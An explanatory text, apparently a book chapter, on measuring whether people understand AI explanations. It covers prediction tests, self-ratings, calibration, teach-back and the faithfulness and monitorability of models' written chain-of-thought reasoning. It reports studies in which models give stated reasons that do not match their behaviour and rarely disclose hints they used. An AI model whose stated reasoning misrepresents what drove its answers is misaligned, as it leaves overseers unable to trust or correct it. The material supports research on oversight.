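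Finally, a person can predict well by using a clue that tends to accompany the true reason. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who predicted accurately from fully faithful explanations, only 12 could name the true rule. Nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, since abstract wavy lines are hard to describe. Others may have found a different clue that usually gave the same answer.

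### Using altered cases to expose a false clue

An officer at the bank might notice that the model often refuses hotels and other seasonal businesses. The model refuses them because they tend to send quarterly accounts, which it misreads. Suppose all the firms in a test have healthy yearly cash flow and no overdue tax. Suppose also that 90% of the seasonal firms send quarterly accounts and 90% of the others send yearly ones. An officer who predicts refusal for every seasonal firm and approval for every other firm will be right 90% of the time.

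To find out what she is relying on, the examiner takes a hotel's file, replaces the quarterly accounts with yearly ones and changes nothing else. He then takes the file of a firm that isn't seasonal and replaces its yearly accounts with quarterly ones.

| Firm | Accounts cover | Model recommends | Officer who goes by type of business predicts | Officer who goes by period predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
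| Hotel | A quarter | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Hotel | A year | Approval | Refusal | Approval |
| Dentist | A quarter | Refusal | Approval | Refusal |
| Dentist | A year | Approval | Approval | Approval |

On these four files, the accuracy of the officer who goes by the type of business drops from 90% to 50%, while an officer who knows about the accounting period gets all four right. A random sample would contain few yearly accounts from hotels, so the examiner has to create them.

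Altered cases can also show that a model's stated reason is false. Mayne and colleagues describe a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would choose to continue again.

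A poorly chosen alteration can spoil the test. Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews included phrases no reviewer would write, such as "vibrant with devoid events". Mayne and colleagues warn that a case too far from the original may test general knowledge instead of understanding. In their example, taken from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, people need to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

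Mayne and colleagues also criticise tests that change only one feature at a time, because a model may respond to combinations of features. The bank's model, for example, may overlook overdue tax only when the cash flow looks healthy. They therefore used real records that differed from the original in no more than two features. Changing one feature is still the clearest way to separate the effect of the accounting period from that of the type of business, so the bank would need some files with one change and some with two.

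The examiner must run the model on every altered file instead of assuming what it will do. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so even someone with perfect understanding might not score 100%. Mayne and colleagues measured this by running the model Qwen3-32B repeatedly. They calculated that a person who always predicted its most common answer would eliminate only 78% of the errors that predictors made without explanations. A bank could run the model on each file several times and leave out the files on which the recommendation keeps changing.

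### Language models as test-takers

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases. Five models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

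Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements were nearly as useful. For example, the normalised gain for the GPT-5 models was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with replacements. The difference is some evidence that a model's explanation contains information about how that model works, but most of the benefit came from reasoning that another model could provide.

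These results are evidence about the explanations, but they don't show whether people would benefit in the same way. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained simple programs to make the predictions and compared the results with those of human tests, including Hase and Bansal's. The programs tended to do relatively well with the explanations that had helped people, which gives some grounds for optimism.

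Hong and Roth's comparison is less encouraging. On the questions their students had answered, a language model matched the students' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explanations improved the students' accuracy by 2 points, but across the full set of questions, explanations improved a weaker model's score by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15.

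The scoring explains part of this difference. The students had to guess every time, but the models could decline, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker model's score from 36% to 66%, mostly because it answered more often. It guessed on 44% of the questions without explanations and 77% with them, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 81% to 85%.

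*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) reported that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanation by doing the original task themselves. The tasks included judging film reviews and matching short biographies to occupations. Predictors given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers matched the original model more than 70% of the time on several datasets.

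The original model was wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that simply gave the correct answers would have scored 50%. To score 70%, a predictor that matched all of the model's correct answers would also have to make at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Balancing the test does not remove this weakness, which also appears in Harris's misreading of the bakery's accounts. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly, and telling the predictors to imitate the original model generally lowered them.

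An earlier remedy was to replace the answer names with labels such as "Class 1", so that predictors could not solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that leak the names. They wrote explanations that revealed only which label stood for which name, for example that one class meant "surgeon". These scored higher than every real explanation method in the comparison, although they contained no information about how the model worked.

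Poché and colleagues used fairly small language models that did not reason step by step, on tasks the models had probably been trained on. They don't claim to have shown that the predictors ignored explanations completely. The explanations helped more on harder tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance. They recommend using difficult tasks, including more of the system's errors, comparing several predictors and checking for leaks.

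More capable predictors don't necessarily solve the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to test how well models explain their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. The models' ordinary explanations helped none of the predictors. When the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues got more positive results, but they studied choices between two answers on structured records, and such choices may be easier to explain.

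A bank could use language models to try out many test questions and discard those that give away the answer or are too easy. It would still have to test the officers themselves, because a language model's score is not evidence of what Harris understands.

### What a high score shows

A high score on a well-designed test shows that a person can predict the system on cases like those in the test. It is also evidence that she understands the system's reasons, and this evidence gets stronger as the examiner rules out other ways of getting the answers right. But the examiner can rule out only the false clues he has thought of. An officer who passes the hotel and dentist test is not relying on the type of business, but she might be relying on the length of the accounts if quarterly accounts are usually shorter.

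Asking people to state the rule is a further check, but the examiner has to consider their answers together with their predictions. With fully faithful explanations, 12 of the 14 people who named Baer and colleagues' rule also predicted at least 80% of the classes. With 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 who named it predicted that many. Some of the other nine may have known what to look for while the band showed them partly the wrong place, though the researchers also point out that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer. A person who predicts well but can't state the rule may still understand it, so the examiner should test her on more altered cases before deciding that she doesn't.

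A low score doesn't prove ignorance either. In their written answers, 23 of Baer and colleagues' 200 participants described only the coloured band, not the line beneath it, so they may have misunderstood how to use the explanation. Hase and Bansal screened people beforehand to check that they understood the explanations and the test, and a bank could do the same.

People taking a prediction test are also told exactly what to think about, whereas an officer at work has to decide for herself when to doubt the model. Researchers would need experiments on oversight to find out whether people who predict the model well also catch more of its errors.

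## Self-ratings, spoken explanations and false confidence

The bank's prediction test takes two hours of each officer's time, and somebody has to find or build 40 suitable files. Asking officers to rate their own understanding of the model would be quicker, but their ratings can be badly wrong. Having them explain the model would also be quicker, and an explanation is better evidence than a self-rating, but somebody has to judge it, and people who talk well have an advantage.

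### Rating scales

Researchers often ask people how strongly they agree with statements about an explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed a widely used questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, to measure how far users feel they understand a system. Its items include:

- "I understand this explanation of how the [tool] works."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail."
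- "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the [tool]."

The examiner adds up the ratings, which takes minutes. Nobody has to interpret the answers, so scorers can't disagree about them. Researchers instead use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check that the items are consistent with one another. It approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly. The scale's alpha was 0.86, which is good, but people can give very consistent ratings and still be mistaken about how well they understand.

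Hoffman and colleagues also had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance because there were so few raters. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some mistakes, so the result doesn't show that people would mark down a false explanation that was well written. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but Baer and colleagues, who used five items adapted from it, consider it unvalidated.

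In their experiment with wavy lines, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with how well people predicted the AI's decisions (0.24 at most). When the coloured band covered just 55% of the right stretch of the line, people's predictions were close to chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw a fully accurate band.

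The ratings were more informative when the band was fully accurate, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. But the correlations were close to zero among the 28 people in that group who predicted fewer than 80% of the lines correctly. A sample of 28 is small, so this is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, ratings are least informative about the people a bank most needs to identify. Officers also have a reason to rate themselves highly if their jobs depend on the ratings.

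### The illusion of explanatory depth

An illusion of understanding means believing that one understands more than a test shows. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated a common form of it in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
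3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, showing how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

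One reason may be that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, an officer who can read and record the model's recommendations may say she understands how the model works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. With the model's written reasons on her screen, the officer may not notice how little she could say without them.

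Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the illusion in people who had seen AI explanations. They studied 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 paid online participants. The system predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan and explained its predictions using SHAP, a method that gives each feature of a case a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. The participants, who had no technical background, tried to work out how the model behaved in general from explanations of single predictions. After the researchers examined their understanding, participants thought they understood the model less well than they had before. Loan officers who learn about a model one file at a time are in a similar position.

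However, a fall in ratings doesn't measure what someone fails to understand. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reported that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. An officer who had just struggled to explain how a zip works might rate their understanding of the bank's model lower without having learned anything about it.

Applying an explanation can reduce the illusion of understanding as well as reveal it. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, compared physics students who only watched an explanatory video with others who then applied the explanation to new situations. The illusion was 0.69 standard deviations smaller in those who applied the explanation, a fairly large effect. Students who knew less physics to begin with were more prone to the illusion.

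Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also count it as an illusion when a student correctly follows a wrong explanation. This happens at the bank if an officer understands every word of an unfaithful explanation and sincerely reports that she understands why the model refused the loan.

### Explanations that make people surer

A persuasive explanation may raise ratings without improving judgement. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people language models' answers with explanations and measured how confident people were in the answers. They then calculated how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

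*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews experiments with 301 participants and reports that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored only 0.59 to 0.60 at this, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, which the explanations did not convey.

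Koch suggests that readers may mistake reading a fluent explanation for understanding it. That is plausible, but the experiments measured confidence in the model's answers, not confidence in one's own understanding.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained AI predictions in seven settings, including credit risk and factory inspection. Everyone saw each chart both alone and with a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the predictive model worked and that they trusted its prediction. With the written explanation, the rating for understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and the rating for trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

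Truss and colleagues did not test whether people had understood the charts, could spot a wrong prediction, or would rely on the system only when they should. They acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or merely created an illusion of it, and their data fit both possibilities. People who trusted the predictions more also tended to feel they understood more, which we would expect in either case.

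The text sometimes included other reasons for trust. In the factory example, people read that similar charts had helped inspectors catch 93% of defects instead of 82%. They could find that reassuring without learning how the model recognised a defect. This example produced the largest rise in perceived understanding.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which users were as satisfied with "placebic" explanations as with ones they could act on. Placebic explanations look like explanations but tell the reader nothing useful. But Koch cites research in which explanations helped people judge their own knowledge by showing them where their reasoning differed from the AI's.

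### Measuring overconfidence

Confidence becomes much more useful when an examiner can compare it with a test score. Calibration is the match between the two. A well-calibrated person who is 70% confident in each of a set of answers gets about 70% of them right. A simple measure is:

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

A positive result means the person is overconfident, and a negative one means she is underconfident. Suppose two more officers, Ellis and Okafor, take the 40-file prediction test. After each prediction, they state how likely it is to be correct, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Each gets 28 right.

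| | Ellis | Okafor |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The officers predict the model equally well, but Ellis doesn't realise how often he is mistaken. If the bank told officers to read a file closely whenever they felt unsure, Okafor would probably catch many of her own mistakes, while Ellis would see no reason to look again. With only 40 files, chance could move either officer's score up or down by about 14 points, so it could easily explain Okafor's gap of 2 points, but not Ellis's gap of 22.

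The overall gap can also be zero when an officer's confidence doesn't distinguish her right predictions from her wrong ones. This would happen if she got 28 right and said "70%" every time. The last two rows of the table can reveal this problem, as can the AUC that Steyvers and colleagues used.

The mix of test files also affects how overconfident an officer appears. Harris predicts that the model will follow the lending rules, which is right about 95% of the time on ordinary files but only 50% of the time in the test. If he kept his usual 95% confidence, he would appear overconfident by 45 points, even though that confidence is right for his normal work. The bank should therefore tell officers beforehand that the model does not follow the rules on half the test files.

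### Explaining the model in one's own words

An examiner can ask an officer to explain how the model reaches its recommendations, a method called teach-back. To score the answer, Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking it into separate claims and counting how many also appear in an expert's explanation. Their expert explanation of cruise control has six claims, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed.

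Suppose a bank engineer has confirmed four claims about the lending model by rerunning files:

- It takes a cash-flow figure from the accounts.
- It compares the figure with the repayments.
- It treats the figure as a year's, whatever period the accounts cover.
- It overlooks overdue tax when the cash flow looks healthy.

An officer who gives only the first two claims scores 50%, the same as one who gives only the last two. But the last two describe the model's faults, so an officer who names them is much better prepared to catch its errors. The bank should give those claims more weight. It should also count false claims against the officer, who could otherwise score well by listing everything the model might do.

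Scorers have to decide whether different wordings mean the same thing, so two people should mark the answers separately. When Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the AI's rule, two coders sorted the 200 answers into "correct", "incorrect" and "none", and agreed on 86.5% of them. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

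Their kappa was 0.745, which implies chance agreement of about 47%. The coders then discussed the 27 answers they had disagreed on and settled on a mark for each.

The method is slow because somebody has to transcribe and mark every answer. It can also miss what people know but can't put into words, as it may have done with some of the accurate predictors in Baer and colleagues' study. Explaining something helps people learn it, so officers should take the prediction test first. Otherwise the explanation exercise may raise their scores on it.

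Hoffman and colleagues describe some quicker versions. In one, the officer reads a ready-made explanation, lists what is good and bad about it, and compares her list with an expert's. In another, she looks for mistakes that the examiner has planted in an explanation. Both require less writing but reveal less of what she would have said unprompted.

### Drawing what depends on what

An officer could instead draw the model's reasoning as boxes joined by arrows. For the lending model, one arrow might run from "cash-flow figure" to "recommendation", with a note that the period has no effect. Scorers can turn each arrow into a claim, compare the claims with the engineer's, and check how well they agree with one another, as they would for written answers. Scoring is easier if every officer starts with the same labelled boxes, but the labels give hints.

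A drawing can show several dependencies at once and doesn't require polished sentences. But it takes time to make, and a plain arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is or when it applies. An arrow from "overdue tax" to "recommendation" would be misleading if overdue tax affected the model's recommendation only when the cash flow was poor.

Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams were no better at predicting the system. In another, operators controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method. To save money, researchers can give slower tasks, such as drawing diagrams, to a representative group of 10 to 12 people. If the results match performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

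### Follow-up questions and fluent speakers

Suppose Harris reads the engineer's report the night before his assessment. He explains clearly that the model treats quarterly accounts as yearly ones and so refuses sound firms. Novak, who discovered the fault, is nervous and says only that "it doesn't look at the dates". An examiner who marks the explanations as they stand, or who is impressed by confidence, will give Harris the higher score.

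The examiner can then ask what the model will recommend in a case that the report doesn't mention. For example, a printing firm has sent in accounts for 18 months, which show a total cash flow of £72,000. It would repay £40,000 a year, so the bank's rules require a yearly cash flow of £50,000.

The firm's yearly cash flow is really £48,000, so the bank should refuse. But a model that treats any figure as annual will use £72,000 and recommend approval. Novak can work this out from what she knows about the fault. If Harris has memorised only that unusual accounts lead to wrong refusals, he will probably say "refuse". As in the prediction test, the examiner should run the file through the model before marking either answer.

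Harris can't rehearse an answer to a question he hasn't seen, and Novak can answer in one word. The examiner could also let officers point to figures in the file and give them time to think, so that the test doesn't simply reward quick talkers. If scorers read transcripts instead of listening, a confident voice will influence them less.

This method depends heavily on the interviewer's skill. A leading question can give away the answer, and officers who receive different questions are hard to compare. The bank could write questions in advance, keep them secret, and ask every officer some of the same ones. Two scorers could then separately mark the recorded answers against agreed criteria. The interviewer could still add questions when an answer is vague. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking when the system might make a bad decision, a question that is especially useful for overseers.

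### When self-ratings are useful

Ratings can still show where people feel confused. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, people gave the lowest ratings to a crowded chart that plots the effects of many features across a whole dataset. A designer could use this to decide which chart to simplify or explain first. In Baer and colleagues' study, fewer than 35% of the people who saw fully accurate explanations agreed that the explanations seemed complete, which suggests that they wanted more than a coloured band.

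Hoffman and colleagues offer a checklist for finding out what people want to know when they ask for an explanation. Someone might tick that the AI's action surprised her, or that she wants to know what it will do next. If most of the bank's officers ticked the second, the bank could show them more examples of how the recommendation changes with the application.

The bank can therefore use ratings when it designs training or screens. It can also compare them with test scores to find officers like Ellis who are more confident than their scores justify. An officer who says she is lost deserves help even if she passes the test, because she may hesitate to overrule the model when she should. The bank should not accept a high rating as a pass, or report higher ratings as better understanding.

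Even good tests of understanding may not predict how well a person and an AI system perform together. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues (2025) cite research by Buçinca and others which found that neither people's own ratings nor their scores on tests of how the AI works predicted joint performance well. Buçinca and colleagues recommend measuring it directly.

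## Testing whether people understand a model's written reasoning

The bank's model gives a few sentences of reasons with each recommendation. Many language models also write a much longer text before they answer, working through the problem and often correcting themselves. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. An overseer could learn more from it than from an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use this text as input when it produces its answer, so the text can affect the answer.

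Developers don't usually train models to write a true or readable account of how they work. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how training mostly rewards written reasoning that leads to a correct final answer.

### Two links between the rationale and the reader

An overseer can learn a model's rationale from its written reasoning only if the text reflects what drove the output and the overseer understands the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) similarly treats reasoning in readable language and reasoning that matches the model's actual computation as separate conditions for monitoring a model.

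Suppose the bank's model writes 60 sentences about the haulage firm. It mentions the overdue tax in an early sentence, sets it aside in the next, and in the rest compares the £21,000 cash flow with the £45,000 that the rules require. The first link holds because the refusal did depend on the £21,000, so the text is faithful. But Harris skims it, remembers the tax, and tells a colleague that the model refused the loan because of the tax, so the second link fails.

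Now suppose all 60 sentences are about how recently the firm started trading, which had no effect on the refusal. Harris reads them all and could summarise them accurately. This time he has understood the text but is wrong about the model's reasons.

Both links can also fail at once, and the two errors can hide each other. If Harris only glanced at the text about trading history and assumed it was about cash flow, as most refusals are, he would be right by luck about why the model refused. An examiner who asked him only that question would give him full marks.

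### How faithful written reasoning is

Researchers can test the first link without any human readers. In one common method, they give the model a question along with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful text should mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models that had used a hint revealed this in only 1% to 20% of cases.

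It also cites Young's comparison of 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download), in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did. In other research, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. A bank therefore can't assume that a more accurate version of its model also writes more faithful reasoning.

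Researchers measure faithfulness in different ways, so these percentages are not directly comparable. A planted hint is also an unusual influence, and a model that doesn't mention it might still report ordinary ones, such as a cash-flow figure. Because the percentages vary so widely, from 40% to 90%, the bank would have to test its own model.

Faithfulness can also vary within a single text. The same paper describes a study in which researchers corrupted individual steps and found that the steps stopped influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. An officer who reads only the last few paragraphs may therefore be reading the part that had the least effect on the answer.

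A model may not need to write out its reasoning for an easy task. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) had models answer over 30,000 questions without writing any reasoning. They estimate that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and that the length of task models can do this way has doubled roughly every year for six years. The bank also gives an officer three minutes for each file in its prediction test. The ability to decide without written reasoning doesn't show that a model did so, but it makes it less safe to assume that the text drove the decision.

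In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but still considered the reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five measures of how well people can monitor written reasoning, including faithfulness scores. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five.

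Many overseers never see a model's full reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven providers showed in March 2026. OpenAI and Google gave only summaries. Anthropic gave developers the full reasoning but ordinary users a summary, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full reasoning to both groups. A summary can leave out the sentence that mattered, so if officers read summaries, the bank should test whether the summaries are faithful.

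### Which sentences influenced which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied the second link. They asked whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each wrote out their reasoning on 15 school maths problems and solved them all. To find out what influenced what, the researchers used deletion:

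1. They split each text into sentences and chose one as the target.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again.
3. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale.
4. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more meant that it had not. They left out everything in between.
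5. They repeated this for every earlier sentence except the one just before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence may simply write it again.

In symbols, sentence *c* influences sentence *t* if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where *q* is the problem, *M* gives the next sentence that the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' writing, so any change came from the deletion. They also checked 200 of the similarity judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

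They then recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees, who all answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed the maths problem and the reasoning up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four had influenced the target, and participants had to pick the one whose removal would change it. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. The best scorers earned a bonus.

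| Texts written by | Average accuracy | Chance-corrected score (baseline 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 29.0% | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.9% | −0.05 |

The overall average was 4 points above chance, or about half a standard deviation. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who had more education, had more experience with AI, or spent longer on a question did no better.

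The participants seem to have shared an idea of how the reasoning worked, and it often led them to the wrong sentence. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct in only 40% of these cases. Their accuracy on Qwen's texts was also too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck across 80 people.

### Whether the question was fair

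Levy and colleagues tried to give people a good chance of answering correctly. The problems were easy, none of the wrong options was a deliberate trick, and the hint showed what would change. But some of the correct answers were very odd.

In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 works out that 16 glasses cost $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price of a glass. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," because when it was deleted, the model stated the total without stopping to check its work. But "Okay, let's see" is not a reason for anything, so someone who could explain exactly how the model reached $64 would probably have got this question wrong.

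The test also counted some changes that hardly matter. In another problem, the model originally divided 16 by 4, and after the deletion it started to work out 25% of 16, which is the same calculation.

Deletion can also miss real influences, because the model could still read the original problem. In a question about a runner, one sentence of the reasoning repeats from the problem that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting it did not change the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters", presumably because the figure was still in the problem. Similarly, deleting "the cash flow is £21,000" from the loan model's reasoning might not change the refusal, even if the refusal depended on that figure, because the model could still read it in the accounts.

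Levy and colleagues regard passing their test as necessary for understanding. They argue that if readers are wrong about which sentences matter, any explanation they build on those sentences may be wrong too. This is a good argument against treating the text as a record of the model's process that anyone can follow, but a weaker argument that readers can't understand why the model gave its final answer, because the participants never had to say what the answer depended on. The participants also had no practice with feedback, which might have taught them that filler phrases can change what a model writes next.

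A loan officer needs to know what would change the model's recommendation, rather than what the next sentence of its reasoning will be. The bank could mark four considerations in the written reasoning, such as the cash flow, the repayments, the overdue tax and the trading history, and ask the officer which one, if changed in the application, would reverse the recommendation. This question tests both whether the text reflects the model's reasons and whether the officer understands the text, so a wrong answer could come from a problem with either.

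### Summaries, explanations and correct solutions

Rewriting a long text can make it easier to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text, each with a different group of 25 people. The first group read DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning about questions such as which events in a person's life overlapped. The second read summaries of that reasoning by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and the third read GPT-4o-mini's explanations of it. The fourth read short, correct solutions that a program had put together from the relevant facts. Each person rated five examples from 1 to 5.

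| Text | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand | Chance of a better rating than raw: following the text | Chance of a better rating than raw: mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 | – | – |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 | 84% | 62% |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 | 80% | 58% |
| Correct solution by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 | 72% | 69% |

The last two columns are effect sizes calculated from the paper's test statistics. Each is the chance that a random reader of that text rated it better than a random reader of the raw reasoning rated theirs, so 50% means no difference. On mental demand, only the programmed solutions were significantly better than the raw text. This is hard to reconcile with the drop from 4.65 to 2.87 for the summaries, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The direction is clear, because people found the raw reasoning hardest on every measure.

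But Bhambri and colleagues asked only for ratings, so participants didn't have to show that they understood the reasoning. For faithfulness, they asked whether the reasoning agreed with the facts in the passage, not whether it matched how the model had reached its answer.

The programmed solutions also received the highest rating, 4.86, for helping people understand why the model had reached its conclusion. But a program wrote them, so they did not record any model's reasoning. If the bank chose the text its officers rated highest, it might choose text unrelated to its model.

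Bhambri and colleagues also used the four kinds of text to train smaller models. Three of the four models answered most accurately after training on the raw reasoning, which people had found hardest to read. Developers who want accurate models may therefore have little reason to make the reasoning readable.

### Visual layouts

Another approach is to keep the full text but organise it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the answer. One layout shows the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline. Readers can click on a phase to see a summary, and then the original sentences. Eighteen people each used both layouts and the raw text, with a different problem each time.

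| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the text was checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Workload (median, 0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The summaries are the best evidence of understanding here, because people had to describe the model's strategy themselves and two researchers marked the descriptions without knowing which layout each person had used. Scores improved by half a point on a two-point scale, but this is only promising, given that there were 18 people and no report of statistical significance. People's estimates of the share of checking improved much more, but that shows very little because both layouts displayed the figure on the screen.

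The block layout significantly reduced workload compared with the raw text, but neither layout saved a significant amount of time. The layouts also did not help people judge the model's answers, though the answers were so easy to check that there was almost no room to improve. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning matches what happens inside the model, so their layouts could help an officer follow an unfaithful text just as well as a faithful one.

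### Long texts that change direction

Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find and explain the errors in a reasoning text. Several complained that the text was too long and repetitive, and one said the model seemed to forget its earlier logic. Four had trouble connecting premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier point. Readers of such a text have to remember which ideas the model has already dropped, which Harris failed to do with the overdue tax.

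The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that flags possible errors and draws lines between each step and the steps that depend on it. In a trial of the tool, one participant noticed that the model had first given some baseball statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". The model later repeated them as established facts without checking anything. The loan model could do the same if it first wrote that £21,000 is probably a yearly figure and later dropped the "probably". An officer who read only the second half would have no reason to question the figure.

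The 16 people in this trial rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text, so the trial can't show how many more errors people find with the tool. In 13 texts where people had already marked the errors, ReasonDiag found about 80% of them, but about 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, given a simple instruction, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct.

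A person can find an error in the reasoning without learning why the model gave its answer, because a model can write a false step that has no effect on its conclusion. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* uses maths problems in which the researchers know how all the quantities depend on one another, so a program can check every step. This checks whether the reasoning is valid, but valid reasoning can still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer.

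### Measuring each link separately

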